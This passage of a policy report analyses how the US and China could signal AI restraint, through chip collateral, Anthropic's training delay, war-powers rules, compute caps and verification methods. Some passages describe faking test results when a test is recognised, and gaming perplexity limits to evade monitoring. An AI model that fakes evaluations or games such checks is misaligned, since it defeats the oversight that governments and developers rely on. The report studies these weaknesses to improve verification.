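In Kydd's game, such collateral reduces G directly. If G is 5 and trust is one third, collateral worth 2.67 makes a first step workable again, and with collateral worth 4.33 a hostile state gains no more by exploiting its rival than by cooperating. So collateral too small to deter a hostile state could still help expose it.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that an amount Congress would accept may be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that such a country might take its chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the attacker would have to strike two targets at once. Another weakness is that a state mostly wants chips for what they compute, and it could copy a finished model home before breaking its word. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to such an arrangement today. The November restrictions on renting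 advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad move policy away from such an agreement.

### Restraint that a state wants anyway

A signal can also fail because it costs a hostile state too little. Patell and Guest give the example of research on making AI systems follow their developers' rules. Companies and governments want this research for their own reasons, so its value as a signal depends on how much they would have spent on it anyway. A government planning to dominate its rivals with AI would especially want AI that obeys it.

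Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, provided a test in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models' capabilities to work such as alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

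Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree about how much the restraint would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the median delay in their model is only 2–3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead, though Lifland suspects that the true delay is slightly longer.

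Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. This may be a larger sacrifice. Lifland estimates that such a wait, if kept up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a model from Lifland's group and find that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

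The purpose of the training delay matters more than its length. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and to protect their weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. A company or country intent on winning would want both. Investors don't seem to have considered the delay much of a sacrifice either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though share prices move for many reasons.

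The delay was also not meant to reassure Beijing. Amodei insists in his essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the essay also backs three bills in response to worries about China. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers of AI seriously, but almost no evidence that an American lead would be safe for China.

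### Companies and their governments

Anthropic is not part of the American government, but foreign governments may not distinguish between the two as Americans do. Patell and Guest point out that the Pentagon has awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

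Beijing need not credit Washington with Anthropic's caution, because a government can buy or commandeer what a company builds without being bound by the company's scruples. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. Parekh also reports that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed, but neither Washington nor Beijing did. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Beijing dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

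Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate a slowdown. A national pause would be a far greater sacrifice than Anthropic's delay. But it would mainly show that Washington was afraid of the technology, and a government that hoped to dominate China could be afraid of it too. That might be enough to start negotiations between two governments that both fear losing control, but Beijing still wouldn't know what America would do with a lead once the technology was safe.

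Chip exports are a better test, because the government controls them and they directly affect the balance of power. Stan reports that Washington licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips each. A state that wanted to dominate China would hesitate to sell it as many as 750,000 of them. But it might sell them to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, and a government with no strategic purpose might sell them for the revenue. The American trade representative said that export controls had not come up at the May summit, so Washington was hardly presenting the licences as a gesture of restraint.

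Few of the chips arrived, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Beijing may have distrusted the offer or wanted to protect its own chipmakers. In either case, the United States gave up very little. The November restrictions then moved policy in the opposite direction, so an observer in Beijing who had taken the licences as a sign of American intentions would have had to reconsider within months.

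### Domestic policy as a signal

McManus and her coauthors offer a way to avoid the danger of going first. In the article that Penn State summarises, they argue that a state's domestic choices can indicate its foreign intentions without giving a rival much to exploit. In 1986 Gorbachev freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and over the next two years the number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000. American officials began to revise their view of Moscow before the 1987 missile treaty that Kydd emphasises.

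The theory applies only if the choice pays off in much the same way whatever the rival does and the preferences behind it are correlated with the state's aims abroad. If the payoff depends little enough on the rival's actions, a benign state will take even a very large first step when trust is very low. This removes the upper limit on α, the size of that step, so the step can be large enough to work as a signal even when the prize is large.

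AI rules tend to be either worthwhile whatever a rival does or unattractive to a hostile state, but not both. China's regulations on generative AI, in force since 2023, make companies keep politically forbidden material out of their services. This benefits the Communist Party whatever America does, but the Party would want such rules whether it was planning aggression or wanted to be left alone. American proposals for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing have the same weakness, since a hostile government would also want its models to be safe.

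A legal speed limit on AI development would reveal more about a state's intentions, because it would slow a state that was racing for domination. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60–90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. But the payoff would depend heavily on whether China used the delay to catch up, so the fear of exploitation would return. The proposal is also far from adoption. Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

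The most promising domestic rules govern who may use force. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a stronger role in any decision to strike first and tighter oversight of covert action. A president who hoped to exploit a decisive advantage would have more reason than others to resist such limits, and a law might stay in force even if the president changed their mind or left office. The cost of these limits would depend less on China's behaviour than the cost of a slowdown would, as long as the president could still respond to an attack.

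Members of Congress introduced bills to reform war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, and none became law. The 2014 bill would also have left a large gap. It defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

China would find it harder to send this signal. Its legislature does not check the party leadership, so a law requiring the legislature's consent to a first strike would reassure nobody in Washington.

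## Whether AI restraint can be seen, verified and told apart from military preparation

Kydd's model assumes that each state sees the other's first move. Washington and Beijing can see some of each other's AI activity, such as the construction of data centres, but most kinds of AI restraint concern what the machines inside are computing, which neither state can easily see.

### What outsiders can see

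The data centres that train the most advanced models are large buildings with enormous power supplies, and satellites can photograph them. Factory output and trade records give some idea of how many AI chips a country has. Anyone can test a released model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a state watching from outside can learn the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably learn the details of the rival's computations.

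*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that testing released models leaves large gaps. A government may use unreleased models for cyberattacks or disinformation, and a dishonest developer may recognise a test and fake the result. Algorithms are even harder to observe, because they take up almost no physical space. A better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, so two countries with identical data centres may be able to build very different models.

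Another hidden route to progress is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The questions can look like ordinary customer traffic to the stronger model's owner, and the training usually needs far less computing than training the original. A country could therefore respect a limit on large training runs and still narrow the gap by copying its rival. A lab that skips a training run because it plans to copy someone else's model also looks much like one holding back for safety. Harack and colleagues list distillation among the open problems in evaluating models.

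### Checking a declared system

Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare their large computing clusters, meaning those with thousands of advanced chips, and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones.

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing. Inspectors could check this as follows.

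1. The developer stores its code, its training data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training, in a form that it cannot later alter.
2. Sensors at the data centre record its power use, from which inspectors estimate how much computing it did.
3. On a small cluster that both sides trust, inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that each leads from one saved copy to the next.
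4. They add up the computing that the declared work required. If the total falls well short of the sensors' estimate, the data centre was also doing something else.

This is one of six methods that Baker and colleagues describe, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved system software and log their activity | Versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
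| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors and repeated training | The four steps above | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up, but success depends on how loyal the staff are to the violator |
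| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Has precedents, but staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already possible, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and create a jointly checked data centre for running tests on secret material. Both assessments date from July 2025 and depend on governments wanting the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes "substantial political will".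 The steps Washington and Beijing have announced in 2026 don't include building any of these systems.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Inspectors can check a declared training run more easily than they can rule out a secret system, because they know where to look and false records may contradict each other. To rule out a secret system, they have to search everywhere, and finding nothing may only mean that the other side hid it well. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb.

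Chips offer the best hope for verification because inspectors can count them. They could start from the factories' output and check that the chips reached declared data centres. But if a country has a million AI chips and 1% of them are missing from the records, those 10,000 chips are enough for what Baker and colleagues define as a large cluster. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to look for small sites as well.

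A violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. Baker and colleagues point out that a system of checks is therefore only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would expose a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time, a careful violator would hide a data centre and face a 40% risk of being caught.

### How much detection the model needs

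The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states secretly defect. Monitors expose a defection with probability d and never accuse a state wrongly. A state then appears to cooperate either because it is benign, which has probability t, or because it is hostile and has escaped detection, which has probability (1 − t)(1 − d). After seeing apparent cooperation, the other state's trust is

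t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − d)].

With the payoffs from the earlier worked example, a benign state cooperates in the second round only if its trust is at least one half. This requires

d ≥ (1 − 2t)/(1 − t).

Hidden defection also changes how large the first step should be. A hostile state still gives up α/3 by cooperating, but it gains from cooperating only if its defection would have been detected. It therefore defects if α ≥ 2td. A benign state is newly tempted to protect itself by secretly holding back, since it may still keep the other side's goodwill. If each state knows when the other has caught it, a benign state with trust below one half cooperates only if α ≤ 2td/(1 − 2t). Both limits are d times what they were when every move was visible.

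| Trust (t) | Lowest workable d | Smallest α at that d | Largest α at that d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33% | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 89% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The governments that most need reassurance therefore need the best monitoring. Catching 40% of violators is enough at a trust of 0.4, but a trust of one third requires catching 50%. If monitors also wrongly accuse a compliant state 10% of the time, that requirement rises to 55%, and at least one state is falsely accused in 19% of benign pairs.

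Combining methods would help. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden data centre, there would be an 88% chance that at least one exposed it, which is nearly enough at a trust of one tenth. Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as largely independent. That seems optimistic for the methods that rely on people, since the same government could both frighten whistleblowers and coach staff before interviews.

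### What to measure

Even with full access, inspectors would need a measure of what a model can do. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score means better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Pachocki suggested that developers agree on perplexity limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

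Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, accepting that competitors would learn more about the company's position. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, used these scores and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At that rate, OpenAI's models improve as much on this measure in about seven weeks as they used to in a year, so inspectors who took several months to uncover a violation might uncover it too late. The pace may not last, though. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was probably catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years.

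Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data but found three drawbacks in using it to set limits, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). First, perplexity misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit could therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a developer could easily worsen its score without weakening the model. Third, a limit might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

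*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell a subtler one from a legitimate change in method.

Good evidence also supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity. A limit near GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If this holds for the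 leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve the standard over time. That may work for companies that let auditors read their code. A limit between governments is harder to rely on, because a developer could keep finding better algorithms without using them, then break the limit and catch up quickly. A hostile state would therefore give up less by complying than its scores suggested. Inspectors could also measure perplexity only on the models that the state let them test.

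### Civilian use, military use and secrecy

AI's dual use makes restraint harder to interpret even when outsiders can see it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that dual use alone need not prevent an agreement, since every modern arms control deal has limited something with some civilian value. The prospects for agreement depend more on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

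Inspectors need closer access when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also deeply integrated, that access exposes more information unrelated to the agreement. An inspection thorough enough to find violations then reveals more than a state will tolerate, and agreements tend to fail.

Inspection poses a similar problem in arms control generally. According to Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the main obstacle is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. Inspectors sent to count one weapon may also learn about others, or about where to aim an attack.

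AI comes close to the worst case for verification, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and close inspection could expose secrets. The same chips can train a model for drug discovery or one for planning air strikes, and a single general-purpose model may help with both. Inspectors allowed to read everything in a data centre could steal trade secrets, customers' data and the model itself.

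Confidential computing is the most promising answer to the secrecy problem. Both sides first read and approve a test program. Protected hardware then runs it on one side's secret model, using the other side's secret questions, and releases only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and Beijing has reason to doubt American-designed chips. A pass would also show that the model met the rule but not what its owner meant to do with it.

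### A compute cap and a ban on AI in launch decisions

A cap on the computing used to train any one model would apply to both military and civilian uses, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They would mainly need to know how much computing took place. The drawback is that the cap would cover a whole industry, including companies with no military purpose.

The cap would also become less effective. As algorithms improve, developers can build stronger models with the same computing power, and distillation would let them build on models trained elsewhere. Baker and colleagues think no fixed limit could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

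A violation would also be hard to interpret, because a company might exceed the cap for profit or because its government told it to. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments promise to report violations on their own territory. If a rival later found a violation that a government had not reported, this would suggest that the government was complicit.

A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would have a plainly military purpose and hardly affect the economy, but it would be hard to verify. The banned software might need only a few chips, far below the scale that most verification methods cover, and could closely resemble permitted software that analyses radar data for early warning. To confirm that a state wasn't using it, inspectors would have to examine the state's nuclear command system, and what they learned there could help an enemy plan a first strike.

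Harack and colleagues think rules on AI-enabled weapons can barely be verified today and expect only limited improvement after five years of work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions a ban on AI in nuclear systems as a possible agreement but leaves how to detect unauthorised use to future research.

A launch ban, like the Lima pledge, can probably last without inspection but reveals little about either government's intentions. A compute cap could reveal more, since a state racing for dominance would badly want to break it, but without inspection neither side could know whether the other had broken it.

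### When partial monitoring is enough

Supporters of verification reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let both countries slow AI development without naive trust. The detection formula partly supports them, because at a trust of 0.4, catching one violator in three is enough. But the formula doesn't contain α, so a smaller first step doesn't reduce the detection needed, only what a state loses if the other side fools it.

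Monitors may also get more than one chance. If they have an independent 20% chance of finding a secret programme each quarter, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three quarters and an 89% chance within ten. This would make a slow, continuing violation risky. But a programme that escapes notice once may be hidden well enough to escape again, and ten quarters is a long time at the present pace of AI development.

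A stronger reply is that monitoring can limit the damage in the second round. Suppose early warning halves a benign state's loss from being exploited in that round. In the worked example, the trust the state needs to cooperate then falls from one half to one third. A state whose initial trust is one third no longer needs any detection in the first round, and for a state whose initial trust is one tenth, the required detection rate falls from 89% to 78%.

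Governments could also choose first steps that are easier to check. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can skip some tasks if they only have to verify a narrower claim, such as how a state used certain chips. A government could, for example, reserve 20,000 chips for agreed civilian work in a data centre open to its rival's inspectors. The inspectors could confirm this without searching the rest of the country, but they would not know what share of its computing power the government had given up. If it had declared 200,000 chips, the share would appear to be 10%, but if it had hidden another 200,000, the true share would be 5%. If trust is one third, a step of the right size could still work despite an error that large, but if trust is one tenth, the range of workable steps is too narrow for that.
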